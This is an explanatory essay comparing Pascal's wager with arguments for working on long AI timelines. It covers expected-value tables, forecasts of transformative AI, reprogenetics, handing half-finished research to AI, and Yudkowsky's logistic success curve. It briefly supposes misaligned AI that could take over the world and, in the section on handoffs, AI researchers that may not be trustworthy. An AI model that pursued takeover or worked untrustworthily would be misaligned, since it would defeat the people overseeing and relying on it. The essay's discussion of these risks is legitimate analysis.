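# Pascal's wager and long AI timelines

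## Pascal's wager, expected value and the spread of AI timelines

Pascal's wager is an argument for belief in God from the seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal, who set it out in three or four pages of his *Pensées*. Pascal argues that someone who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that he does, because the bet risks something finite and may win something infinite. The argument is not meant to prove that God exists.

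People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar argument. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will transform the world, and many of them think it will be soon. Some planners argue that a late arrival deserves more weight than its probability suggests, because work begun now could achieve much more with more time. They multiply a small probability by a large benefit and base their decision on the result. Philosophers still disagree about when that is a sound way to choose.

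### Pascal's decision table

Pascal's wager uses expected value. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosophers Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, start with a coin toss in which heads wins $10 and tails costs $1. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50. Declining has an expected value of zero, so a person who maximises expected value takes the bet.

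Pascal's case has the same layout. Here p is the probability that God exists, and f1 to f4 are ordinary finite values:

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 | ∞ |
| Do not wager for God | f2 | f3 | f4 |

The argument needs the values in the table and two further premises: a rational person gives God's existence some probability p above zero, and a rational person maximises expected value. The expected value of wagering for God is then (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f1). Any positive fraction of infinity is infinite, so this sum is infinite, while the expected value of not wagering is finite. This holds whether p is one in two or one in a trillion, and however pleasant a life without religion would be. A doubter can reject the argument by setting p at exactly zero, but that requires complete certainty that God does not exist, which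 Hájek and Jackson think may be dogmatic.

But an infinite reward also gives other strategies the same expected value as wagering for God. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does a lottery with a million tickets, only one of which commits the player to God. Hájek argues that the same may be true of anything a person might do, as long as it leaves some chance of ending up a believer. Another difficulty, the many-gods objection, is that rival gods might also offer infinite rewards.

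Standard decision theory rules out infinite values. Its classical versions include the continuity axiom, under which, if someone prefers C to B and B to A, some gamble between C and A is exactly as good to them as B. If C is salvation with infinite value, B is one dollar and A is nothing, no such gamble exists, because any nonzero chance of salvation is better than the dollar and a zero chance is worse.

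Several modern defenders of the wager have therefore swapped the infinity for a very large finite number. They lose less by this than one might expect. Pascal was addressing real people, and there are finitely many of them, so there is some smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence. A payoff large enough to win at that probability wins for everyone else too. Call the finite value of salvation f. Rearranging the table, wagering for God comes out ahead when

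f − f2 > ((1 − p) / p) × (f3 − f1)

For the wager to be worth making, the gain from having wagered if God exists must exceed the odds against God multiplied by the loss from having wagered if God does not exist. Someone who puts p at one in a hundred and the loss at 1 needs a gain above 99. At one in a million, the gain has to be above 999,999. The finite wager therefore depends on estimates of the probability and the payoff, which the infinite payoff made unnecessary. Anyone free to name a bigger payoff can rescue the finite wager at any probability, as the stranger does in the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. Michael Rota defends a finite wager that requires a much higher probability, arguing that a person should wager on Christianity if they think it at least 50% likely.

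### From God to AI timelines

An AI timeline is the time until AI has transformative effects on the world. Writers set different thresholds for "transformative". In the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the word for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that its aims were not the ones its makers intended. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition only after that point will probably run into severe disruption.

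Since nobody knows the year, a person's view of the timeline is a spread of probabilities over many years. Two figures summarize it: the median, which is the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. Ord thinks the spread should be wide because well-informed people disagree, and anyone who settles on a narrow range must believe that those who disagree have almost no chance of being right. Many of the forecasters known for a single date also have wide spreads.

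Most of these curves climb quickly to a peak and then fall slowly to the right. The far end of that slope, with the late arrival dates, is the tail. According to a reply on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the slow fall is partly because computing power and the number of human researchers grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more calendar years.

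The wager on long timelines goes like this:

1. Transformative AI may arrive late.
2. If it does, what people do now achieves far more than it would if AI arrived early.
3. So the late arrival should guide what people do now, even though it is unlikely.

The second step is a claim about leverage, which is how much good an effort does if a given timeline is correct. The argument then uses expected value to reach the third step. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. The slow project does 100 units of good if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early, while the quick project does 5 units if AI arrives early and none if it arrives late.

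| | AI arrives late (5%) | AI arrives early (95%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow project | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Quick project | 0 | 5 | 4.75 |

The slow project has the higher expected value, even though it has a 95% chance of coming to nothing. With zeros in the other cells, this holds whenever the ratio of the payoffs (here 20 to 1) is larger than the odds against a late arrival (here 19 to 1). Small changes reverse the result. If the chance of a late arrival is 4% instead of 5%, the quick project leads by 4.8 to 4. If the chance stays at 5% but the slow project does only 90 units of good, the quick project leads by 4.75 to 4.5. Probably nobody can estimate the value of, say, a new research field to within 10%, so a wager this close is a poor guide to which project to choose. A payoff ratio of several hundred would make the wager much more robust, if someone could justify it.

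### What forecasters now expect

"Long" timelines have become shorter in the past few years. Helen Toner's 2025 essay *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, which Ord summarises, describes the change. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected human-level AI in roughly 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign that it would come within 30 years, if it came this century at all. Now many firm believers in long timelines expect it in 10 or 20 years. Ord's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. At the other end, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. An argument for betting on long timelines may therefore refer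 to different decades depending on when it was written.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He compares his curve with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo is probably the best-known forecaster of short timelines, but his curve was also wide. In early 2026, he forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His curve peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Forethought's breakdown by American presidential term puts 24% of his probability after January 2037.

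His dates have moved a good deal, and in both directions. With AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group arrived at dates for full coding automation three to five years later than those from the model behind *AI 2027*. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had pulled his median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.)

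On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows things down. Once that exists, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. The team also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo's tail beyond 2037 is presumably thinner now than at the start of the year.

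The evidence for such a large shift is hard to check. Anthropic redacted the most important part, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely, agrees with the direction of the update but puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he also warns against any plan that needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI fall far short of what the forecasts of a fast take-off imply. But he uses little if any Anthropic data, and METR's report is about Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

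Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, describes the survey's demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which leaves a 20% chance of no agreed AGI this century. The panel's median year, 2050, applies only if AGI comes before 2100.

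Ord notes that the average forecast of the time until AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" one, so the choice of definition alone moved the date by about four years. Some prominent forecasts don't define AGI. Lee makes this complaint about the prediction "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report 2026*. Inc. Russia reported in November, also without defining AGI, that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

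The last column below applies the rule from the funder's example to each of these tail probabilities. It shows the leverage the slow project needs, which is how many times more good it must do if timelines are long than the quick project does if they are short.

| Forecast | Event | "Late" means | Chance of late | Payoff ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | After 2038 | 50% | 1 |
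| Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | More than 100 years away | 10% | 9 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, in Forethought | AI on a par with top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | After January 2037 | 24% | About 3 |
| Halstead, August 2026, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | After January 2035 | 20% | 4 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, June 2026 | AGI that most of the panel accept | Not before 2100 | 20% | 4 |

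A Pascalian gamble is a choice driven by a tiny probability of an enormous payoff, and none of these probabilities is tiny. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives late, and works on something that would do ten times as much good in that case, is making an ordinary bet. The probability shrinks when an author defines "late" as centuries further away, or multiplies the probability by the chance that one particular project makes any difference.

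These percentages are still uncertain. The AI Futures Project's model gave a nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, but Brendan Halstead thought that was too confident and lowered it to 80%. His correction roughly doubled the chance of a later arrival, to 20%, and it came largely from his judgement about how far to trust a model. The group's forecasts since August also assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or the companies themselves slow AI development, the real chance of a late arrival is higher than the one in the table.

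Forecasters' record with small probabilities is not reassuring either. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's report as showing that it was. The large panels may err the same way. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. This gives reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, though 18 months of errors are weak evidence about the chance that AGI will not arrive before 2100.

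So anyone who makes the wager on long timelines has to say exactly which event they mean and how small its probability is. They also have to say how they estimated the payoff, which none of these forecasts can supply.

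## Projects that need years or decades: a book and human genetic enhancement

After writing *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, Toby Ord thought he had no time to write another, because transformative AI might arrive before it had a real effect. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have one. The author has to plan it, win a contract, write it and wait for the publisher, and the book then needs a year or more to influence enough people.

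Ord now thinks this argument is weaker than it looked. In the Forethought essay, he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book would be worthless once AI arrives, it still keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had with no deadline. For someone who puts the chance at 40%, the book keeps 60% of that value, and at 70% it keeps 30%.

Ord also expects work on AI safety and governance to be less neglected in future, so an hour of direct work does more good now than it would later. This favours quick projects over the book, and he thinks this effect sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late. He gives no figure for it, so the last column below is based on the assumption that direct work now is worth 1.5 times as much as the same work in five years.

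| Chance that AI comes before the book has its effect | Value left | How many times better than a quick project the book must be | The same, if direct work now counts 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 80% | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.3 | 5 |

These ratios are not very hard to meet. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. The lower rows matter to anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, since a book begun now would have its effect in about 2031.

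Ord's evidence that slow projects can pay off comes mostly from his own circle. When he started *The Precipice*, he worried that AGI was too close, but the book came out in time to draw people into the field. Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage giving to effective charities, has grown to more than 10,000 people. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but Ord picked them knowing they had worked, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed.

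By Ord's estimates, the book would have enough time to make a difference in four cases out of five, so it is not a wager on long timelines. A project that takes decades is much harder to defend.

### Raising human intelligence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, worked for seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how to keep AI from destroying humanity. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem and that probably nobody alive is. He now wants to make smarter people through reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children.

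He made the strategic argument before the current rush of forecasts that AGI is near. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he claimed that if AGI came within five years, everyone would die, because nobody would have worked out how to avoid a misaligned AI by then. He added that this does not make early AGI any less likely, but it does affect what people should work on. Many people can do nothing useful about a five-year timeline, and he thought they should work on things that help in twenty or fifty years instead of worrying about it.

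Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI comes late. A long project cuts existential risk by 5 percentage points in that case and does nothing otherwise, so its expected benefit is 0.5 points. A short project helps only if AGI comes early, which has a 90% chance. The long project wins as long as the short one cuts risk by less than 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56 points, when AGI comes early. The threshold changes a great deal with the odds:

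| Chance of a late AGI | Expected benefit of the long project | The long project wins if short-timeline work cuts risk by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 points | 45 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.56 points |
| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.051 points |

If nothing can save humanity from an early AGI, short-timeline work reduces risk by zero, and the long project is the better choice at any probability of a late AGI above zero. That zero makes the probabilities irrelevant, as the infinite payoff does in Pascal's wager. If short-timeline work instead reduces risk by one percentage point, it is the better choice when the chance of a late AGI is 10%. Nobody can measure the effect of alignment research to within a percentage point, so at those odds the choice depends on how literally one takes the claim that "everyone dies" if AGI comes early.

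Benson-Tilsen did not need to take it literally, because he expected AGI to come late. In 2023 he gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, a further 40–45% over the following 45 years, and a median of about 2075. He called these very rough guesses. On those figures, the first row of the table applies, and short-timeline work would have to cut risk by about 45 points to compete. His argument is a wager on long timelines only for someone who expects AGI much sooner than he does.

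### "Isn't AGI coming too soon?"

By 2026, many of the people Benson-Tilsen wanted to persuade had much shorter timelines. He answered them in August, in *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026). He concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, because the people born through it would still be children or would barely have started work. He also says that the piece collects arguments for one side.

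Benson-Tilsen's most direct answer is that nobody should be very confident (roughly, above 80%) that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He thinks today's AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out and written down. People still learn from far fewer examples and are better at forming new concepts. He also doesn't expect AI to speed up the most important research much, because a lack of programmers was never what held it back. METR's November finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress is evidence against this expectation. He could reply that faster progress on current methods is not progress on the missing ideas. A measurement of speed at one company probably won't settle this disagreement about what AGI requires.

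Then he works out what reprogenetics is worth to someone who does expect AGI soon. He uses a hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of reaching year n without AGI is (1 − h)^n. Suppose faster work on reprogenetics means that humanity is safe from year 40 instead of year 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived in those ten years:

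(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

Benson-Tilsen gives the results for hazard rates of 5% and 10%. The third row below uses his formula with a rate of 16%, which implies a median of four years, about the same as Daniel Kokotajlo's median in early 2026.

| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Benefit of being safe at year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 12.9% | 5.2 points |
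| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.5% | 0.96 points |
| 16% | 4 years | 0.09% | 0.08 points |

Even at 10% a year, which he considers extremely aggressive, the benefit is a reduction in existential risk of about one percentage point, which would be an enormous achievement. At 16%, the reduction is less than a tenth as large.

A constant hazard rate probably understates his case, though. Kokotajlo's curve left at least a 10% chance of AGI arriving after 2050, whereas a constant rate of 16% leaves less than 2%. They differ because someone who is unsure how hard AGI is will lower the yearly odds as decades pass without it. The value of a forty-year project depends on the probability of a late arrival, and two people with the same median can disagree about that probability by a factor of ten.

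Other simplifications favour reprogenetics. The formula treats any AGI that arrives before humanity is safe as a certain catastrophe, so someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one half should halve the benefit. It also assumes that the enhanced generation succeeds, and that present work brings that success forward by ten years. If the work gains only one year, moving safety from year 50 to year 49, the benefit at a 5% hazard rate is 0.4 percentage points. If there is also only a 1 in 10 chance that the smarter generation makes humanity safe, the benefit falls to 0.04 points.

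The ten years are hard to check as well. Benson-Tilsen thinks the genetics is mostly worked out, because scientists can study the genes and abilities of people already alive, and that the remaining work is in stem-cell biology. One commenter on the *FAQ* objects that the evidence covers small effects of single genes. Nobody knows whether these effects still add up when a child has very many of the variants, or what the side effects would be, and finding out could take decades. Benson-Tilsen agrees that pushing any one trait too far would be dangerous, but he expects large gains before that point.

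Critics have also suggested raising the intelligence of adults, who would not need 15 or 20 years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join such an effort if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that, he expects it to take decades too. He thinks nobody has a method that would clearly work. Each trial of a drug, brain implant or cell transplant might take months or years, and each volunteer provides only one data point.

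Benson-Tilsen has a better argument for slow projects if AGI development might be paused. He ranks stopping or slowing that development as a top priority, and a pause would make AGI more likely to arrive late. But a pause only provides time, which someone has to use to find a lasting solution. If the enhanced generation is the only solution available, bringing it forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. So a person who works for a pause, and thinks it has a fair chance, has a reason to fund slow projects even if they expect AGI very soon without one.

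### Why a good project might get no money

Benson-Tilsen argued in 2023 that funders would give the slow project too little even if the forecasters with short timelines are right and it is worth less than the fast one. Each funder looks at the same list of priorities, pays for the top few items and does not check what the others are paying for. A project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 never reaches the top of the list, so it gets nothing.

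Suppose ten funders have $1 million each. The first million spent on fast projects does 10 units of expected good, the first million spent on slow projects does 6, and in both cases each further million does half as much as the one before. These numbers already account for the probabilities of AI arriving early or late. If every funder picks the fast projects because they are better, the total is about 20 units, compared with 31 if five funders pick each kind. When all the money goes to fast projects, the tenth million adds only about 0.02 units, but it would have added 6 if spent on slow projects.

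This argument is much more modest than the wager on long timelines. It implies only that late arrival should get a share of the money, not that it should guide every decision, and it works with ordinary probabilities. But it holds only if returns fall quickly and the slow field really is neglected. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the neglect by asking whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on speeding up human intelligence enhancement. If a field's progress grows with the logarithm of its size, and the fields matter equally, the 3rd person contributes a thousand times as much as the 3,000th. But a field that small may lack the laboratories and money that a 3rd person would need to be useful.

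The evidence for neglect is mostly impressions. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen says that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much emphasis on plans that help if AGI comes within ten years. Ord similarly sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and thinks the AI safety community may have gone from hedging against an early arrival to betting on it. He admits that he doesn't know, because nobody has a full picture of what everyone is doing.

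Benson-Tilsen adds that the shortage can sustain itself. People expect no funding for slow projects, so they do not propose them. Funders then see no good proposals and conclude that they are missing little. In a related online discussion in 2019, one participant had noticed that people answered long-term proposals with "but timelines are short", meaning anything from 5 to 25 years, yet planned at most two years ahead. He recommended learning to make fifty-year plans first and cutting them down afterwards.

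Another participant asked why anyone would need to master fifty-year plans before ten-year ones, since the opposite order seemed more natural. People replied that practice on the harder problem makes the easier one routine, and that people should learn to make a plan that can work at all before trying to make one under severe limits. One of them thought talk of expected value had made this worse, because people who believe the situation is desperate come to expect the right action to look like a long shot, and stop asking whether their plan would succeed. That is a fair warning to both sides, since a forty-year genetics programme and a two-year rush to solve alignment can both be long shots.

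### Handing unfinished work to AI

Slow research might be useful even if AGI comes soon. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, points out that AI systems may soon do much of the research on alignment. People will have to tell those systems what to work on, and they can do that better for a line of research that someone has already begun and partly understood. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on the AI's judgement. So a theory that humans would need decades to finish may still be worth starting. Nesov has in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and act on them. He says his argument does not require a significant chance of a long timeline.

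Several readers doubted that the handoff would happen. One argued that the AIs will research whatever the leaders of AI companies respect, so they will neglect unpopular theories. Another answered that companies sell access to nearly their best models, so outsiders can direct the research themselves. But companies could stop selling access once their models become dangerous or profitable enough to keep in-house, and if progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind the best could be far weaker. The AI doing the research also may not be trustworthy, which is the problem the research was meant to fix.

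One critic accepted the idea of a handoff but guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful. Even so, the handoff would add a lot to a project's expected value. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of having enough time. Without a handoff, its expected value is 10% of its full value. If a handoff preserves a tenth of that full value in the other 90% of cases, the total rises to 19%. With only a 1% chance of enough time, the total is about 11%, nearly all of it from the handoff. For theoretical work, then, the timeline's length may matter less than whether an AI can make good use of half-finished ideas. The critic also worried that half-finished ideas might send the AI researchers in the wrong direction if the ideas are wrong, and he suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do.

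Nesov's argument is weaker for reprogenetics, because AI could take over the laboratory work but the children would still need 15 or 20 years to grow up.

### When odds become Pascalian

People sometimes dismiss all such projects as Pascal's wagers. Brennan replies in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that the label fits only when the probabilities are absurdly small, such as 1 in a sextillion (1 followed by 21 zeros). People who work in AI safety told Brennan that the chance of human extinction in the next decade was 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and everyone reasons about odds like these.

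Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, looks for the point where this stops being true. He regards 1 in 100 as clearly ordinary and 1 in 10 billion as plausibly Pascalian, and suggests 1 in a million as a cautious line. He thinks nobody should reject a project above that line just because success is unlikely. His evidence is that sensible people already act on such odds. Airline pilots plan for an engine failure before every take-off, although such failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers look for asteroids that could wipe out humanity, although the chance of an impact is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. Lewis allows that some of these precautions may cost too much, but an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would show that without a special rule against small probabilities.

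Whether a risk counts as ordinary depends on how one divides it. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking adds about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who did it every day for 80 years would have roughly a 1 in 5 chance of injury. If the habit is divided finely enough, the risk from each part falls below any threshold, even though the habit is plainly dangerous. Lewis therefore relaxes his rule and counts a risk as ordinary if it comes to at least 1 in a million on some reasonable way of dividing it.

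A commenter on Lewis's post thought the source of a probability mattered more than its size. If good astronomical data showed that a tracking programme had a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, it would make sense to use that figure, but a made-up figure could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that weak evidence matters but preferred to lower the estimate and then use it as usual. On either view, reprogenetics looks worse than asteroid defence, because there are no past cases from which to estimate whether smarter people would make AI safe. Brennan adds that whichever option looks best has probably been overestimated, and that these errors tend to be larger for speculative projects.

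The odds that matter in all these cases are the odds that you make the difference, as Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal’s mugging even if p(doom) is high*. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the stranger almost certainly can't change it, so paying him would be foolish. By the same reasoning, a high risk from AI does not show that one person's work on it is a sensible bet. Thornley thinks it usually is, because a few companies and governments will make the main decisions and most people are only a few acquaintances away from someone in charge. This suggests that a person's chance of making the difference is well above the stranger's, although it doesn't give a figure. A reply to Thornley's post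 adds that many actions are available, and that together they can change the risk substantially even if each one does little.

This matters a lot for Benson-Tilsen's project. Suppose that 100 people share the credit for bringing reprogenetics forward by ten years, and that the smarter generation has a 1 in 10 chance of making humanity safe. Both numbers are invented, but not obviously unreasonable. At a hazard rate of 5%, each person's chance of making the difference is about 1 in 19,000. At 10% it is about 1 in 100,000, and at 16% about 1 in 1.3 million, just past Lewis's line. Even at 16%, the 100 people as a group have a chance of about 1 in 13,000, which is still on the ordinary side of the line.

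The estimate should also include the chance of doing harm. Another commenter on Lewis's post proposed testing an argument for an action by checking whether it supports the opposite action equally well, and ignoring it if so. The argument for reprogenetics does not obviously fail this test, since there is at least a mechanism by which smarter people would help. But smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner, and the *FAQ* deliberately leaves out the ways in which human enhancement could raise the risk from AGI. When the expected benefit is a twentieth of a percentage point, a fairly small chance of making things worse is enough to cancel it.

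## Planning for the worlds in which humanity survives

Benson-Tilsen planned for a late AGI partly because he thought an early one was hopeless. Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on risks from AI, reached a similar plan through different reasoning. In January 2023 he asked whether a person should plan for the median future or the median among futures in which people succeed in aligning AI. He gave a 70% chance of AGI within 20 years, defining AGI as an AI with far more power to shape the world than human civilisation has. For planning, though, he used about 30 years, which he called a very cursory estimate.

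The numbers differ because Ladish thought success would take extra time. He assumed that AGI without alignment means human extinction. In more than 80% of the futures where people build an aligned AGI, he expected them to have first gained over five extra years. They might do this by agreeing to delay building AGI, or by solving alignment in a limited way, building an AI with limited abilities, and using it to negotiate for more time.

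Considering only the futures in which humanity survives can make long timelines much more probable. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of coming early and a 30% chance of coming late, and humanity has a 1% chance of surviving an early arrival and a 50% chance of surviving a late one. The total chance of survival is 0.7% + 15% = 15.7%. Late arrivals account for about 96% of that total, so the probability of a late arrival rises from 30% to about 96% if we assume humanity survives.

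Ladish still saw a great deal of urgency, because 30 years was not his forecast. Most of the extra years would exist only if someone delayed AGI. In his plan, work on coordination, or on a limited AI safe enough to help, therefore had to succeed on the short timeline, before AGI arrived. Alignment research had a later deadline because it could use the time this work gained, although he suspected that some of the added years would be less useful than others.

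One reader thought it was a mistake to plan around any median. If a new virus has a 10% chance of being extremely lethal, people should prepare for both a lethal pandemic and a mild one. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much effort to put into each case.

### The logistic success curve

One answer uses what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the logistic success curve. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds, L, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Going back from log odds to probability gives

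p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The chance of success, p, forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against its log odds, L. The curve is nearly flat when success is very unlikely or almost certain, and steep in between. Its slope is p(1 − p), so work that adds a small fixed amount to the log odds raises the chance of success by that amount times p(1 − p).

At p = 1% the slope is 0.0099, and at p = 50% it is 0.25, about 25 times as steep. The pattern is similar for larger changes. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of survival to just under 2% and a 50% chance to about 67%.

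Now suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving if AI comes early and a 50% chance if it comes late, and let q be the probability that it comes late. Work aimed at the late case is the better choice when

q × 0.25 > (1 − q) × 0.0099

which is true when q is above about 3.8%. The threshold is very sensitive to the chance of surviving an early arrival:

| Chance of survival if AI comes early | Slope, p(1 − p) | Late case deserves the effort if its probability exceeds |
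|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 16% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 39% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

People who put early survival at 1% and at 5% are both very pessimistic and would probably agree about most things, but their thresholds differ by a factor of four. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve gives a 24% chance that AI arrives after January 2037. Someone who shares that curve should work on the late case if they put early survival below about 9%. An ordinary pessimist with the same curve, who puts early survival at 20%, should work on the early case.

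These thresholds assume that the same work moves the log odds equally far in both cases. With more time, research can build on itself, which favours the late case. But a late arrival leaves time for many other people to do the work, and an hour spent on an urgent problem may achieve more. Nobody has data on how the effects compare, but if work on the early case moves the log odds five times as far, the 3.8% threshold rises to 16.5%.

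A second problem affects Ladish's rule directly. If a late arrival were 99% safe, the slope there would be 0.0099, the same as at 1%. With the earlier odds of 70% early and 30% late, and 1% survival in the early case, nearly 98% of the futures with survivors would be late ones, yet a given push would do more than twice as much good in the early case. Effort matters most in futures where survival is in doubt, which are not always the ones where most survivors live. Ladish's rule gives good advice only when the two roughly coincide, as they do when late survival is near 50%.

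Yudkowsky applied the curve to his own life. He fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and partly burned himself out, because he thought those years would matter more than later ones. By April 2022 he thought the chance was so close to zero that he could try a little less hard.

### Assuming the world is easier than it is

Yudkowsky explained this in an April Fools' Day piece announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". Ladish, who had heard him make the same points at other times, thought most of it was serious. Yudkowsky measured dignity in log odds of survival. Doubling tiny odds barely changes the percentage chance of survival, but it adds as much to the log odds as doubling larger odds. He hoped this measure would keep people working even if they didn't believe they would win.

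He then considered an argument similar to the wager on long timelines. Someone has a clever scheme for saving the world, but there are strong reasons to think it can't work. If it can't, everyone is dead anyway, so all the expected value lies in the worlds where it does. By this reasoning, the person should act as if the scheme will work.

Yudkowsky thought not, partly because people in practice do not stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. He wrote that if the expected-value argument were sound at all, a person could use it only once.

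The arithmetic supports him. If someone makes several independent assumptions with a 10% chance each, the probability of the world they are planning for falls quickly:

| Assumptions at 10% each | Probability that all hold | How many times more good the effort must do there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 2 | 1% | 99 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 999 |

If the chance of survival in the likely case is 1%, the logistic curve makes effort up to about 25 times as valuable in other cases, which is enough to justify one such assumption but not two. To justify three, the chance of survival in the likely case would have to be below roughly 0.025%. Three assumptions may also be more probable together than they look if they are related, since a government that takes AI seriously enough to negotiate is also more likely to pay for inspections. But a person who adds assumptions one at a time, without keeping count,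 won't notice whether they are justified together.

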